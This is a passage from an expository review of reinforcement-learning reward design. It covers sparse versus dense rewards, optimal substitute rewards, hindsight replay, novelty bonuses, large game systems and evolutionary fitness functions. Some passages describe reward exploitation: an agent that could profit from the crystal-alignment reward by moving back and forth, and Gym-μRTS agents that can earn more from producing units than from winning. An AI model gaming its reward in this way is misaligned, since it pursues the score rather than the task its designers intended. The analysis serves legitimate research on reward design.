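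Suppose the robot starts in the middle of a long corridor and could earn 0.8 by going left. The designer's guess for the right-hand side is 0.3. If β is 1.5, the right-hand side can be worth at most 0.45, so the algorithm soon stops going right and never explores the states farther along. If β is 3, the cap is 0.9, so the algorithm can't rule out that side. A guess with a large β may therefore save no exploration, even when it correctly favors going left.

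Gupta and colleagues prove a bound on the reward that the algorithm loses while learning. The main term depends on how many states the hint fails to rule out. The number of episodes needed to reach a given average loss per episode grows in proportion to that count, so ruling out half the states saves about half the episodes. This saving is much smaller than the exponential savings in the previous section, because the comparison is with a learner that explores systematically instead of guessing. It can still be very large if the hint rules out nearly all the states.

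Their simulations in small mazes are consistent with this. The hints helped a lot in a corridor with a useless right-hand half, and much less in a corridor where the only way to explore was also the way to the goal. However, the researchers made the hints by multiplying the true optimal values by random factors, so the results show how much a good hint helps, but not how easily a designer can come up with one. They also used the hints in the bonuses and caps, not as extra reward, so the theorem does not directly cover the usual practice of adding rewards for progress.

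*Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* compares rewards that a learner receives in the usual way. In a small grid world, its authors drew about 10 million random reward functions that gave every state its own value. Only about 5,000 of them, or 0.05%, made the intended policy optimal, and even these differed widely in how quickly a standard algorithm, Q-learning, came to prefer the intended actions. (Q-learning keeps an estimate of the long-run reward for each action in each state and updates it after every move.)

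The same paper compares reward designs on a chain of 60 states, where the learner starts at the left end and has to reach the right end. Rewarding only the goal worked badly. A penalty of 1 for every step worked much better, even though it gives no information about where the goal is or whether the learner is getting closer. The penalty lowers the learner's value estimate for each action it has tried, so untried actions look better and the learner explores more systematically.

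The researchers then added 19 evenly spaced subgoals. Giving every subgoal the same small advantage over ordinary states made learning slower than using only a goal reward and a step penalty. Learning was much faster when the subgoal rewards rose towards the goal. To explain the difference, the researchers measured how short-sighted a learner could be and still find the intended policy best. A discount factor γ is usually taken to mean looking about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. By that rule, the equal subgoal rewards require about 20 steps of foresight, the goal reward with step penalty about 13, and the rising subgoal rewards about 6. A carefully designed reward for every state requires only about one. An equally dense reward that made good and bad actions nearly equal in value performed much worse.

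The researchers had to give their program the correct policy before it could compute the best reward designs. The paper is therefore better evidence about what makes a reward easy to learn from than about how to find such a reward for an unsolved task.

### Choosing a reward to suit the agent

All of these designs keep the designer's intended policy optimal. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, drop that requirement. They separate the score by which the designer judges the agent from the reward that guides the agent's behaviour. The optimal reward problem is to find

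R* = argmax over R of E[U(h)],

where h is the history that results when a particular agent acts in its environment guided by R, and U(h) is the designer's score for that history. If the search includes the designer's own reward, the best reward it contains can never score worse than that one. The interesting question is when it scores better.

This departs from the advice in Sutton and Barto's standard textbook that designers should use rewards to tell a robot "what you want it to achieve, not how you want it achieved". Singh and colleagues still consider that good advice for people who write rewards by hand, but they found their own rewards through extensive computer searches that tested each candidate by the designer's score.

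Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, applied the idea to agents with specific limits. In their main example, a simulated bird collects worms on a 3 × 3 grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer's reward is 1 when the bird eats a worm and 0 otherwise. The bird can see the worm, learns what its moves do by counting their results, and plans a fixed number of moves ahead.

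The bird never needs to plan more than eight moves ahead. If it plans only three moves ahead, it often has no worm within range, so all its actions look equally good and it wanders at random. The researchers let a search combine the reward for eating with a bonus for actions the bird had not taken recently in its current square. The bonus is 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action there. This bonus makes the bird explore the corridors systematically until a worm is within range.

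The researchers varied the planning depth from 0 to 9, searched for the best reward at each depth, and tested each one in 200 runs of 200,000 steps. At depth 0, the bird does not plan and acts randomly whatever the reward, so the substitute reward made no difference. At depth 8 and above, the designer's own reward already led to optimal behaviour, so no substitute could improve on it. The substitute reward helped most at the depths in between, and in some cases a bird using it did as well as a bird that planned two moves further with the designer's reward.

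This result supports the idea that a limited agent benefits from a different reward, but the benefit does not always grow as the limit tightens, because an agent can be too limited to use any reward. Sorg and colleagues expect the same pattern for other kinds of limits, although this experiment varied only one kind in one small world.

They also conjecture that an unbounded agent gains nothing from a substitute reward. In his thesis, Sorg treats this as following from the definitions, because he defines the unbounded agent as the rule for choosing actions from past experience that does best by the designer's score. Changing the reward can't produce a better rule. No real system meets that definition for every task, but depth 8 was enough to meet it in this one. The amount of computation that makes substitute rewards unnecessary therefore depends on the task.

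### When more planning does not help

In a second experiment, Sorg and colleagues let the bird plan practically without limit but restricted its information. It could now see a worm only when standing on the same square, and it couldn't remember which corridors it had just checked.

| Agent | Worms per step | Worms per 10,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acts at random | 0.0060 | 60 |
| Plans with the designer's reward | 0.0000086 | 0.09 |
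| Plans with the best substitute reward | 0.0745 | 745 |
| Remembers which corridors it has checked | 0.1153 | 1,153 |

With the designer's reward, the bird ate fewer than two worms in 200,000 steps on average, far fewer than a bird that moved at random. Its model predicted food where it had once found some, so it kept returning to the same place. The best substitute reward gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to the bonus for actions not taken recently, because the bonus had to outweigh the false predictions. With this reward, the bird recovered about 65% of the performance of the agent with memory.

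Singh and colleagues report results on the same task for a lifetime of 10,000 steps. The bird ate about 1 worm with the designer's reward, 61 when acting at random, and 409 with the substitute reward.

Potential-based shaping could not have produced this improvement, because the bird already computed the optimal policy for its faulty model and shaping leaves that policy unchanged. Sorg proves more generally that if two routes have the same start, end and number of steps, potential-based shaping adds the same total to both, whereas an unrestricted reward can favour one of them. For some limited agents, the best reward therefore changes the optimal policy.

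Two further experiments show how this can help. In one, the bird's sensors could not distinguish between the two squares of a dark room. With the designer's reward, the bird went in and out on the same side because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other side. The best substitute penalized places where the model made errors and gave a small bonus for unfamiliar actions. The bird then took the long way round and ate 0.0895 worms per step instead of 0.0138. In the other experiment, a fan blew the bird back, and a reward of the same type increased the worms eaten per step from 0.0335 to 0.0806. Each reward also worked well in the other world, so a reward that compensates for an agent's weakness may transfer between tasks better than one that describes a particular route.

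All these substitute rewards are dense, but they reward exploration or penalize confusion instead of rewarding steps on the way to the worm. The experiments are therefore good evidence that limited agents can need extra feedback, but weaker evidence that designers have to break the task into rewarded steps.

### When learning time is short

The agents in these bird experiments were limited in planning, perception or their model of the world, and more training would not have removed those limits. Sorg says that this part of his thesis ignores how fast the agent learns. Evidence that a small training budget requires a denser reward would have to come from experiments in which learning time matters.

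In one such experiment, Sorg and colleagues used Acrobot, a two-part arm that has to swing its tip above a line. Each step the arm needed to complete 50 episodes lowered the score, so slow learning was penalized. At every resolution tested, the best reward they found was close to −0.1 plus the height of the tip, a typical dense reward for progress. It beat the designer's reward, a penalty for each step, except at the coarsest resolution, where the agent could not represent the task well enough to use the height information. This supports the first claim for only one budget, because the researchers varied the agent's resolution but kept the number of episodes fixed.

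The boxes experiment by Singh and colleagues shows how a reward can prepare an agent for a task before the task exists. The agent lives on a 6 × 6 grid with a box in two of the four corners. A closed box normally contains food, which escapes one step after the agent opens the box, so the agent has to eat immediately. In one version, the agent lives for 20,000 steps and the boxes stay empty for the first 10,000, so a reward for eating can't teach it anything about boxes during that time.

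The researchers searched 54,000 reward functions. The best one for this version gave 0.3 or 0.5 for eating, −0.05 for most hungry states and −0.01 when the agent had just opened a box, so opening a box was penalized slightly less than doing anything else without food. During the empty period, the agent learned where the boxes were and how to open them, and it could use that knowledge when food appeared. It then ran back and forth between the two boxes, whereas an agent with the best reward based only on eating mostly waited beside one.

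Some of the other rewards made agents keep both boxes open even more often, but those agents spent too little time eating. The search rejected these rewards because it scored each one by how much food the agent ate over its lifetime. Someone who manually designed a bonus for opening boxes would need a similar test to notice the problem.

Potential-based shaping also fit poorly here, because its effect fades as the agent learns, and the agent might have stopped opening boxes before they contained any food. Singh and colleagues also note that 10,000 or 20,000 steps were generally too few for the agent to reach an optimal policy. But they did not vary the length of the agent's life separately from the food supply, so the experiment can't show how the best reward depends on the budget.

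Sorg's thesis tests how the best reward changes with the length of the agent's life, using a world called Fish-or-Bait. Worms lie in one corner of a 6 × 6 grid and fish in another. The designer values a worm at 0.04 and a fish at 1. Eating worms is easy to learn. To catch a fish, the agent has to pick up a worm, carry it past barriers without eating it, and use it as bait. Sorg varied the agent's lifetime from 1,000 to 50,000 steps in increments of 1,000, and searched for the best reward at each length. He compared each result with the designer's own reward, shifted up or down by whichever constant worked best. He allowed these shifts because they affect how Q-learning explores.

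The best reward changed with the lifetime:

| Lifetime in steps | What the best reward taught | Reward for worms | Reward for fish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 12,000 | Eat worms | Slightly positive | None |
| 12,000 to 25,000 | Eat worms and avoid fish | Strongly positive | Strongly negative |
| 26,000 and above | Catch fish | Strongly negative | Strongly positive |

An agent needs about 12,000 steps to learn to catch fish. If it lived only somewhat longer than that, it would have too little time left to benefit, so the best reward kept it away from fish. Once lifetimes reached 26,000 steps, fishing was worth learning, and the best reward penalized eating the bait. With the designer's reward, agents switched to fishing only at lifetimes of 40,000 steps, so the better reward made fishing worthwhile with about a third less experience.

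The substitute reward did better at every lifetime, though its advantage was small for lifetimes under 26,000 steps. Above 40,000 steps, the advantage stayed at about 450 points, the value of 450 fish. A constant total advantage is smaller per step in a longer lifetime, which fits the idea that a good reward gives the agent a head start. The score includes everything the agent earns while learning, so a designer who cares only about the final policy, as is common when training a system before use, would give less weight to that head start.

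This is direct evidence that the training budget affects which reward is best, but the reward's density did not change. At every lifetime, the reward depended on whether the agent had just eaten a fish, a worm or nothing. A shorter budget changed which behaviour the reward encouraged, and in the middle range it produced a reward that reversed the designer's preference between fish and worms. An agent trained with that reward scores well in its first 25,000 steps, but if it keeps running, it goes on eating worms and its total falls behind that of an agent that learned to fish.

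### The cost of finding the reward

These comparisons leave out the computation needed to find the substitute reward. In the boxes experiment, testing 54,000 rewards in 200 environments each, for at least 10,000 steps in each environment, would take more than 100 billion steps. That much computation isn't worthwhile for one agent that lives for 10,000 steps, but it could be if many agents used the same reward.

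*Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) counts the computation spent on improving the reward. Its agents divide their computation during use between planning and improving their own reward. It compares them with agents that spend all their computation on deeper planning with the designer's reward. On a small foraging task, the agents that improved their reward did better with less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. With more time, deeper planning did better, and it was optimal at a depth of 11.

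When the researchers gave the agents a model of the environment, the same kind of crossover appeared at a limit of about 8 milliseconds in a larger foraging world and about 4 milliseconds in a simulated taxi task. When the agents had to learn the model themselves, improving the reward helped at every limit tested in the foraging world, partly because the learned rewards encouraged exploration. Improving the reward did not work well in the taxi task with a learned model. Bratman and colleagues suggest that the planning part of the agent was changing too quickly for the other part to learn which rewards helped.

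Another experiment used the board game Othello, which has about 10^28 positions on a full-size board. Learning a reward nearly doubled the time per decision at the largest planning setting, but agents that learned a reward still played better than agents that spent the same time per decision on planning alone. This makes it less likely that the effect is limited to tiny grid worlds.

However, all these tests limited computation per decision, and each Othello agent had 30,000 games to learn from. A few hundred attempts may not provide enough experience to find a good reward this way. The designer would then have to base the reward on knowledge of the task or on earlier agents with similar weaknesses.

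## Robots and games trained from scratch

Sorg's experiment with worms and fish varied the training budget but not the density of the reward. Several experiments with neural networks instead keep the budget fixed and train the same agent once with a sparse reward and once with a dense one.

### The same agent with two rewards

Oppliger, Stifter and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to line up crystals for X-ray experiments. The agent sees the pattern of spots that a crystal scatters onto a detector, and it can turn the crystal by up to ten degrees around each of two axes. It succeeds when a chosen axis of the crystal points along the beam to within five degrees. The sparse reward deducts 1 for every step and adds 100 for success. The dense reward also adds 100 for success, but at step t it pays

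100 × (d_{t−1} − d_t) / (d_0 √t),

where d_t is the angle to the nearest target after step t and d_0 is the angle at the start.

The agent learned more slowly with the sparse reward than with the dense one, but did equally well by the end of training. The compute budget was modest; the standard run for cubic crystals, the type used in this comparison, was 200,000 steps on one graphics processor.

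The sparse reward probably worked because an untrained agent that turns the crystal at random will sometimes succeed. A cube has six equivalent axis directions, and about 1% of all possible directions lie within five degrees of one of them.

The learning curves also give a rough idea of what would have happened with a smaller budget. Someone who stopped training early would have preferred the dense reward, although the two rewards did equally well by the end. This comparison is rough because the agent's exploration noise fell on a fixed schedule over the first 100,000 steps, and a designer with less time would have shortened that schedule.

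The factor √t lets an agent game the dense reward slightly. If the target is 40 degrees away, moving ten degrees closer on the first step earns 25, and moving ten degrees back on the second loses only 17.7, so the agent gains 7.3 while ending where it started. The reward for success is much larger, at 100, and the agents trained with the dense reward reached a success rate of 100%.

In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) found that sparse rewards did much worse than dense ones. They trained standard algorithms on small battles from the strategy game StarCraft, on the key-and-door task, and on landing a simulated spacecraft. In StarCraft, the dense reward was given for damage and kills as well as winning, while the sparse reward depended only on the outcome. For the key-and-door task, they added a potential-based reward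 for progress towards the key, the door and the goal.

| Task | Training steps | Success with dense reward | Success with sparse reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StarCraft, 8 units against 9 | 2 million | 94.8% | 0% |
| StarCraft, 3 units against 5 | 2 million | 69.8% | 0% |
| StarCraft, 8 units against 9, mixed types | 2 million | 6.3% | 0% |
| StarCraft, corridor map | 2 million | 0% | 0% |
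| Key and door | 10 million | 11.7% | 0% |

The landing task used 10 million steps. Its sparse reward was +100 for a landing, −100 for a crash and 0 for running out of time. With wind, agents trained on this reward averaged −18.7, so they crashed more often than they landed, and landed in at most about 41% of attempts. With the dense reward the average was 148, but that figure includes terms for position, speed and fuel use, so the two averages can't be compared directly.

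These results are good evidence that a dense reward can determine whether training works within a given budget. They are weaker evidence about how much budget the sparse reward would have needed, because a run that scores zero after 2 million steps might succeed after 3 million or never. The corridor map also shows that a dense reward may not be enough. On the key-and-door task, the algorithm, a deep Q-network (Q-learning with a neural network), was part of the problem. Its input covered only the squares near the robot, and it had no memory of earlier inputs, which may be why it mostly failed even with the dense reward.

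Neither Oppliger and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues varied reward density and budget together, which would be the most direct test of the claim that small budgets require dense rewards.

### Learning from failed attempts

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), from a group at OpenAI, presents a way to learn from a sparse reward without making it denser. It starts from the observation that a hockey player who misses the net to the right has still learned how to hit a point to the right of the net, while a standard algorithm learns almost nothing from the miss.

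The method requires a policy that takes a goal as part of its input. Suppose a robot arm has to push a box to point A:

1. The arm makes an attempt, and the box ends up at point B. The reward is −1 for every step on which the box is not at its goal, so every step of this attempt earned −1.
2. The algorithm stores the attempt in its memory with the original goal, A.
3. It stores the same attempt again with B as the goal and recalculates the rewards. The steps on which the box was at B now earn 0, so this copy records a success.
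4. It trains on a random sample from the memory, which contains both kinds of copy.

The second copy is valid because the goal affects which actions the arm chooses but not how the box responds to them. As the arm gets better at reaching points it first reached by chance, it gradually learns to reach the assigned ones.

Andrychowicz and colleagues first tested this on a puzzle with no physics. The agent sees a row of bits and flips one per step until the row matches a target. A deep Q-network solved the puzzle for up to 13 bits (about 8,000 possible arrangements) without hindsight replay, and for up to 50 bits (about a quadrillion) with it.

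The researchers then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, to slide a puck to a point beyond its reach, and to lift a box to a point in the air. The training schedule totaled at least 160,000 episodes. The arm learned none of the three tasks from the sparse reward alone, but it learned all three almost perfectly when the researchers added hindsight replay. On a real robot, the lifting policy succeeded in two of five trials at first, and in all five after they retrained it with noise in the box's position.

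The researchers also tried shaped rewards based on the distance between the box and the target, or on how much each step reduced that distance. With these rewards, the arm failed at all three tasks, with or without hindsight replay. Adding a reward for moving the gripper toward the box did not help. The researchers suggest two reasons. A reward based on distance differs from the success criterion, which is only whether the box is close enough to the target at the end. It also penalizes clumsy pushes, so an arm that can't yet control the box may learn to leave it alone, which the researchers saw in some runs.

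This is a clear counterexample to the idea that a designer with too little compute to train on a sparse reward has to shape it. It doesn't show that sparse rewards are better than shaped ones in general. The shaped rewards were simple formulas that used little knowledge of the tasks, and the researchers point out that successful shaping in robotics usually takes more complicated formulas. For example, an earlier project that taught a robot to stack bricks used a reward with five carefully weighted terms.

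Hindsight replay also requires failures to be informative. If the arm never touches the box, the box ends where it started, and the relabelled attempt teaches the arm only to do nothing. The researchers came close to this problem with lifting. They could not train it at first, so they started half of the training episodes with the box already in the gripper. They later found that placing some of the targets on the table was enough. *Towards advanced robotic manipulation* (2022) examines the method's weaknesses in simulation and on a real robot, and proposes shaping the reward and the goals as alternatives.

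Lin, Baweja and Held (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, trained a robot to push a rope into a given shape using camera images. The reward was extremely sparse, positive only when the robot's image matched the goal image exactly. In practice, two camera images are never identical, so without relabelling the robot would never have received a positive reward. In about 45% of the training examples, they replaced the goal image with the image the robot saw next, which made each of those examples a success. The results were comparable to those of a robot whose reward used the true positions of the objects.

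They chose such a strict reward because of a preliminary test in which an arm had to reach a point and the reward was sometimes wrong. The arm still learned when the reward missed a large share of its successes, but performance fell sharply as the reward counted more failures as successes. A missed success slows learning, while a false one reinforces moving to the wrong place. The errors in this test were random, whereas a designer's bonus for an intermediate step is systematic, so the result applies only loosely to shaping. It does suggest that when a designer is unsure whether something counts as success, it is safer not to reward it.

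### Rewarding novelty

Hindsight replay suits tasks in which any outcome could have been the goal, and works less well when there is one distant goal and most failures look alike. The standard example of the second kind was *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player has to climb down ladders, jump over a skull and fetch a key before scoring any points. The deep Q-network that made Atari games a popular test in 2015 scored zero on it.

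One response was an exploration bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. A common form is α/√N, where N is the number of the agent's visits to a state and α scales the bonus. The hundredth visit then earns a tenth as much as the first. A screen image rarely repeats exactly, so in 2016 Bellemare and colleagues estimated N from how predictable each image was. With this bonus, their agent reached 15 of the 24 rooms in the game's first level, compared with two without it.

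The bonus makes the reward dense without describing the task, much like the substitute rewards that helped Sorg's bird find worms. But rewarding novelty doesn't always help. Andrychowicz and colleagues tried a bonus of this form on their robot tasks, with 11 values of α and four ways of dividing up the space, and the arm made some progress on sliding but none on the other tasks.

A bonus also fades as the agent collects it, so the agent may stop visiting a promising area before it has explored everything beyond. Go-Explore, which Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2021, addresses this by keeping an archive of the situations it has reached, with similar screens grouped together. It picks a situation from the archive, returns to it without exploring on the way, explores from there, and adds any new situations to the archive. In the simplest version, the program returns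 by restoring a saved state of the game, and once exploration is over, it trains a policy to imitate the best routes it found. These policies averaged more than 40,000 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

Go-Explore needs a lucky guess only once at each stage, because it can return to stages it has already reached. This avoids the exponential number of attempts needed to repeat a long sequence of lucky guesses. The method depends on returning reliably, which is easy in a simulator and harder for a physical robot.

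More recent work often gets the same benefit from a learned model of the environment or from knowledge acquired elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues also trained DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns to predict the results of its actions and practises on those predictions. On the key-and-door task with its original sparse reward, DreamerV3 reached 80% success after an average of 400,000 steps, while the deep Q-network had not reached that level after 10 million. The 400,000 steps exclude DreamerV3's practice on its predictions, so they measure experience in the environment rather than computation.

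The paper's main method needs even less experience. The researchers gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, the source code of each task and let it write a program to control the agent in that task. With the sparse rewards, its programs succeeded in every test of the key-and-door task and of three of the four StarCraft battles. In the fourth battle, they won 56% of the time, compared with 85% when Codex worked with the dense reward. Codex could use at most 1,600 trial episodes per task, and its computation for the grid-world tasks cost less than a dollar on average.

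GPT-6 Astra had already learned a great deal about games and programming, so it wasn't learning from scratch, and the figure doesn't include that earlier training. Still, the result shows that sparse rewards may matter little to a learner that can work out what success requires.

### Game systems with very large budgets

OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team game Dota 2 in 2019, was trained with a dense reward and an enormous amount of compute. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or 20,000 decisions, compared with about 80 moves in chess and 150 in Go. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) write that the goal was to win, but that the reward also included signals such as characters dying and resources collected, which they describe as important for successful training. Team members chose these signals at the start from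 their knowledge of the game and changed them little.

Training took ten months and about 770 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day. Much of that went into versions of the system that the team later changed. A second run used the final design from the start and took two months and 150 petaflop/s-days. The resulting system won over 98% of its games against the first.

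The discount factor helps explain why the extra signals mattered. Berner and colleagues express it as a time horizon, which was 180 seconds for much of their work. At that setting, a win 45 minutes away counts for about three ten-millionths of its full value, so at the start of a game the agent could learn almost nothing from the final result. They later took a skilled agent and continued training it with horizons of 6 to 12 minutes, and it won more often. Even at 12 minutes, a win 45 minutes away counts for only about 2% of its full value. Rewards along the way let the designers use a short horizon, which makes it easier to tell which actions mattered.

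OpenAI also trained an agent without the extra signals, rewarding it only for winning or losing, in a simpler version of the game with one player on each side. According to OpenAI's 2018 announcement of OpenAI Five, this agent learned about ten times more slowly and stalled for a while mid-training. It used 4,500 processor cores and 16 graphics processors, and reached the level of a semi-professional player. Its skill rating was 70, compared with 90 for OpenAI's best agent with a shaped reward. This is the closest thing to a controlled comparison at this scale. It supports a moderate version of the claim that limited compute forces denser rewards, because the sparse reward worked but needed far more training. The announcement does not establish whether the agent would have caught up with more training.

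DeepMind's best-known game systems used sparser rewards, but they also had other help.

| System | Reward | Other guidance | Scale of training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Five (Dota 2) | Winning, plus kills, resources and similar events | Self-play, some hand-written rules | About 770 petaflop/s-days over ten months |
| AlphaZero (chess, shogi, Go) | Game result only | Self-play, search with the exact rules | 5,000 specialized chips to generate games, for 9 hours in chess and 13 days in Go |
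| AlphaStar (StarCraft II) | Mainly game result, plus bonuses for following human strategies | Human games, a league of opponents | 12 agents with 32 specialized chips each, for 44 days |

AlphaZero shows that an outcome reward can be enough to reach superhuman play from a random start. But its training signal was much denser than its reward. Before each move, AlphaZero searched through possible continuations, and its network learned to predict the move the search selected as well as the result of the game, so every position supplied a training target beyond the final result. Self-play also helped. An agent that plays against itself wins about half the time, however weak it is, so nearly every result is informative.

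AlphaStar first learned the basics of StarCraft by imitating human games rather than by trial and error. Berner and colleagues note that its training also used statistics from human replays to guide decisions such as the order in which to construct buildings. OpenAI Five used hand-written rules for some comparable decisions, such as which items to buy.

We therefore can't tell from these three systems whether the compute budget determines how sparse a reward can be. OpenAI Five had a vast budget and still used a dense reward. AlphaZero used the sparsest reward, but its games were much shorter and it could use their rules to plan. Designers do have several substitutes for a dense reward, and each system with a sparser reward relied on at least one of them.

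Shaping may also have drawbacks. Berner and colleagues think that the shaped reward probably influenced OpenAI Five's style of play, though they did not test this. *Gym-μRTS* (2021), a simplified strategy game for research on smaller budgets, uses a similar reward with hand-picked weights. An agent earns 10 for winning, 4 for each combat unit it produces and 1 for each valid attack. Three combat units are thus worth more than a victory, and the designers acknowledge that an agent can earn more from such behaviour than from winning. They track wins and losses separately because a rising shaped reward would not prove that the agent was getting better at the game.

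### What a longer horizon costs

An agent with a distant reward has to reach it and then work out which actions earned it. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) measured the difficulty of working out which actions earned the reward, separately from the difficulty of reaching it, in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*.

Their agent labels handwritten digits and earns 1 for each correct label. Each digit is independent of the ones before it, so an action affects only its own reward. The researchers had the algorithm also credit each reward to earlier actions, over a horizon of about h steps, and varied h from 1 to 256. Since the earlier actions had no effect on the reward, the extra credit added only noise.

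They showed that the variance of the policy update is approximately

Σ + Π(h + 1/h − 2),

where Σ is the noise that the task would have anyway and Π measures the noise from misplaced credit. At h = 1 the second term is zero. At long horizons it grows almost in proportion to h, so going from 128 to 256 steps roughly doubles it. An algorithm can cancel extra noise by averaging over proportionally more data, so the amount of data needed should follow a straight line that starts above zero. The number of labels needed to reach 99% accuracy did follow such a line closely, though less well for short horizons and large models.

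Each extra step therefore adds a fixed amount to the training needed, instead of multiplying it as in a sequence of correct guesses. The digit-labelling agent avoids that multiplication because it never has to search for its reward. Hilton and colleagues stress that their analysis leaves out exploration. Together, the two results suggest that a long wait for a reward requires much more training but is manageable, and that the exponential growth comes from rarely succeeding.

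Hilton and colleagues also estimated how the best network size grows with available computation. A longer horizon mostly increased the computation needed for each size by a constant factor and left the rate of growth unchanged. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) cites this finding in support of adjusting the length of an agent's attempts to its current ability. The amount of training needed differed greatly between tasks. To use computation efficiently, a network of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on a one-against-one version of Dota 2 as on digit labelling. They suspect that longer delays between actions and rewards explain much of this difference, but the tasks differ in many other ways.

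Later work makes it easier to plan large training runs. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, used small runs on two games, Craftax and StarPilot, to predict the results of runs with up to 100 times as much computation. They followed these predictions to set a new record on Craftax, a difficult game. StarPilot gives a reward for each enemy destroyed, so its agents get feedback from early in training.

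Whether such predictions hold for a sparse reward depends on when in training they begin. Hilton and colleagues studied one game with such a reward, CoinRun, in which the agent is rewarded only for collecting a coin at the end of the level. Ten times as much compute reduced the ratio of failures to successes by a factor of about 2.5 on the easy setting and 3 on the hard one. To fit this trend, they excluded the early part of training, in which the agent succeeded less than two-thirds of the time.

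## Evolutionary algorithms and the score they select on

Most of the systems in the previous section improved a single policy by working out which of its actions earned the reward. An evolutionary algorithm skips that step. It tests many policies, gives each a single score for its whole performance, and makes new policies by altering the best. Since it uses only that score, it might seem well suited to a reward that arrives only at the end.

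*Evolutionary robotics* describes the usual cycle:

1. The algorithm generates a population of candidates at random. Each candidate is a list of numbers, such as the weights of a neural network.
2. It lets each candidate control a robot for a while, and computes a score from the robot's behaviour. The formula for this score is the fitness function.
3. It selects candidates with high fitness as parents.
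4. It copies the parents with random changes, often mixing two parents, and returns to step 2.

The optimization budget is the population size times the number of generations times the time needed to evaluate one candidate. Duarte, Oliveira and Christensen, in *Structured Composition of Evolved Robotic Controllers*, evolved a small wheeled robot to find its way out of a room with obstacles. They tested 100 candidates 50 times each in every generation, for 500 generations, which makes 2.5 million trials per run. Each trial lasted up to 100 seconds, so a run would have taken up to nearly eight years of robot time, and they used a simulator instead. Even with that many trials, only 3 of the 10 runs produced a robot that got out in more than 90% of trials.

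### Scores that select nothing and scores that mislead

Duarte and colleagues gave partial credit to robots that failed to leave the room. These robots scored between 0 and 1, depending on how close they came to the exit, while robots that left scored between 5 and 6, depending on their speed. If failure had always scored 0, evolution might never have started because of the bootstrap problem, in which every candidate in the early generations scores 0 and the algorithm can only pick parents at random.

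Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis (2008), in *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics*, give the example of robots that have to find objects and carry them to a nest. If fitness is the number of objects in the nest, a random controller will almost certainly score zero, because it can't navigate, recognize objects or find the nest. When every attempt in a group fails, a policy-gradient method leaves the policy unchanged, whereas an evolving population keeps mutating in no particular direction.

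Deception is a different problem, in which the scores do differ but selection leads away from the solution. Suppose the key-and-door robot starts beside the wall of the room it has to enter, and the key is at the far end of the building. If fitness is closeness to the room, a robot that stays against the wall scores higher than one that heads for the key. Nelson and colleagues give a similar warning about scoring a robot by its straight-line distance to a light in a building full of walls and corridors.

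### How much the designer already knows

Nelson and colleagues surveyed experiments, mostly with real robots, and ranked the fitness functions by how much the designer had to know about the solution in advance.

| Fitness function | Prior knowledge | What it scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | Very high | Agreement with recorded correct outputs |
| Behavioural | High | How the robot acts, such as turning when it senses an obstacle ahead |
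| Functional incremental | Moderate to high | A simple ability first, then harder ones |
| Tailored | Moderate | Partial completion of the task, often combined with behaviour |
| Environmental incremental | Moderate | The same task in increasingly difficult surroundings |
| Competitive | Very low to moderate | Performance against other evolving robots |
| Aggregate | Very low | The final result only |

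The survey found only a loose connection between how hard a task was and how much prior knowledge its fitness function contained. The most complex behaviours evolved at the time combined three or four simpler ones. Some researchers used very detailed fitness functions to evolve them, but others evolved several of the same behaviours with functions that contained little knowledge of the solution. Many experiments on simple tasks, such as avoiding obstacles, used detailed functions that were probably unnecessary. Nelson and colleagues point out that researchers seldom publish failed attempts, so the survey can't establish how often aggregate fitness fails.

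The successes with aggregate fitness are also weaker evidence for sparse rewards than they appear, because many of them scored the distance a robot had travelled. For example, a six-legged robot learned to walk on a treadmill in 23 generations of 30 candidates. A robot that lurches forward two centimetres scores higher than one that stays still, so selection works from the first generation. This is partial credit for the final result, which was enough to remove the exponential scaling in the earlier ten-step example.

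Nelson and colleagues worry that detailed fitness functions mainly optimize a strategy the designer already had in mind. They suggest using a tailored function only until some candidates can do the task, even if badly, then switching to aggregate fitness with competition between candidates.

Doncieux and Mouret (2014), in *Beyond black-box optimization*, classify additions to the score by purpose into goal refiners, which change what counts as a good solution, and process helpers, which only help the search. Doncieux (2014), in *evo to devo*, specifies that a goal refiner adds requirements that change the optimum of the fitness function, while a process helper is intended to leave it unchanged. A requirement to save energy is a goal refiner. Potential-based shaping is a process helper that has been proven to leave the optimal policy unchanged.

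A designer can easily write a goal refiner by accident. In the fitness function that Duarte and colleagues used, every successful trial outscores every failed one. But the algorithm averages scores over 50 trials, so the bonus for speed can favour a less reliable robot. A robot that gets out almost instantly in 80% of trials scores about 4.8, while one that gets out in 90% of trials but uses nearly all the allowed time scores at most about 4.6.

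### Learning within a lifetime

*How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) showed how a population can evolve towards a single rewarded target without partial credit from the designer. Each simulated organism has 20 connections that can be on or off, and only one of the roughly one million (2^20) possible settings is useful. If genes fixed every connection, a population of 1,000 random organisms would contain the right setting about once in a thousand generations, and mating would then usually break it up.

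Hinton and Nowlan therefore allowed a third kind of gene, which leaves its connection undecided. At the start, on average, a quarter of an organism's genes are right, a quarter are wrong and half are undecided. The organism guesses its undecided connections up to 1,000 times and stops if it hits the target. If it has n guesses left, its chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1 + 19n/1,000.

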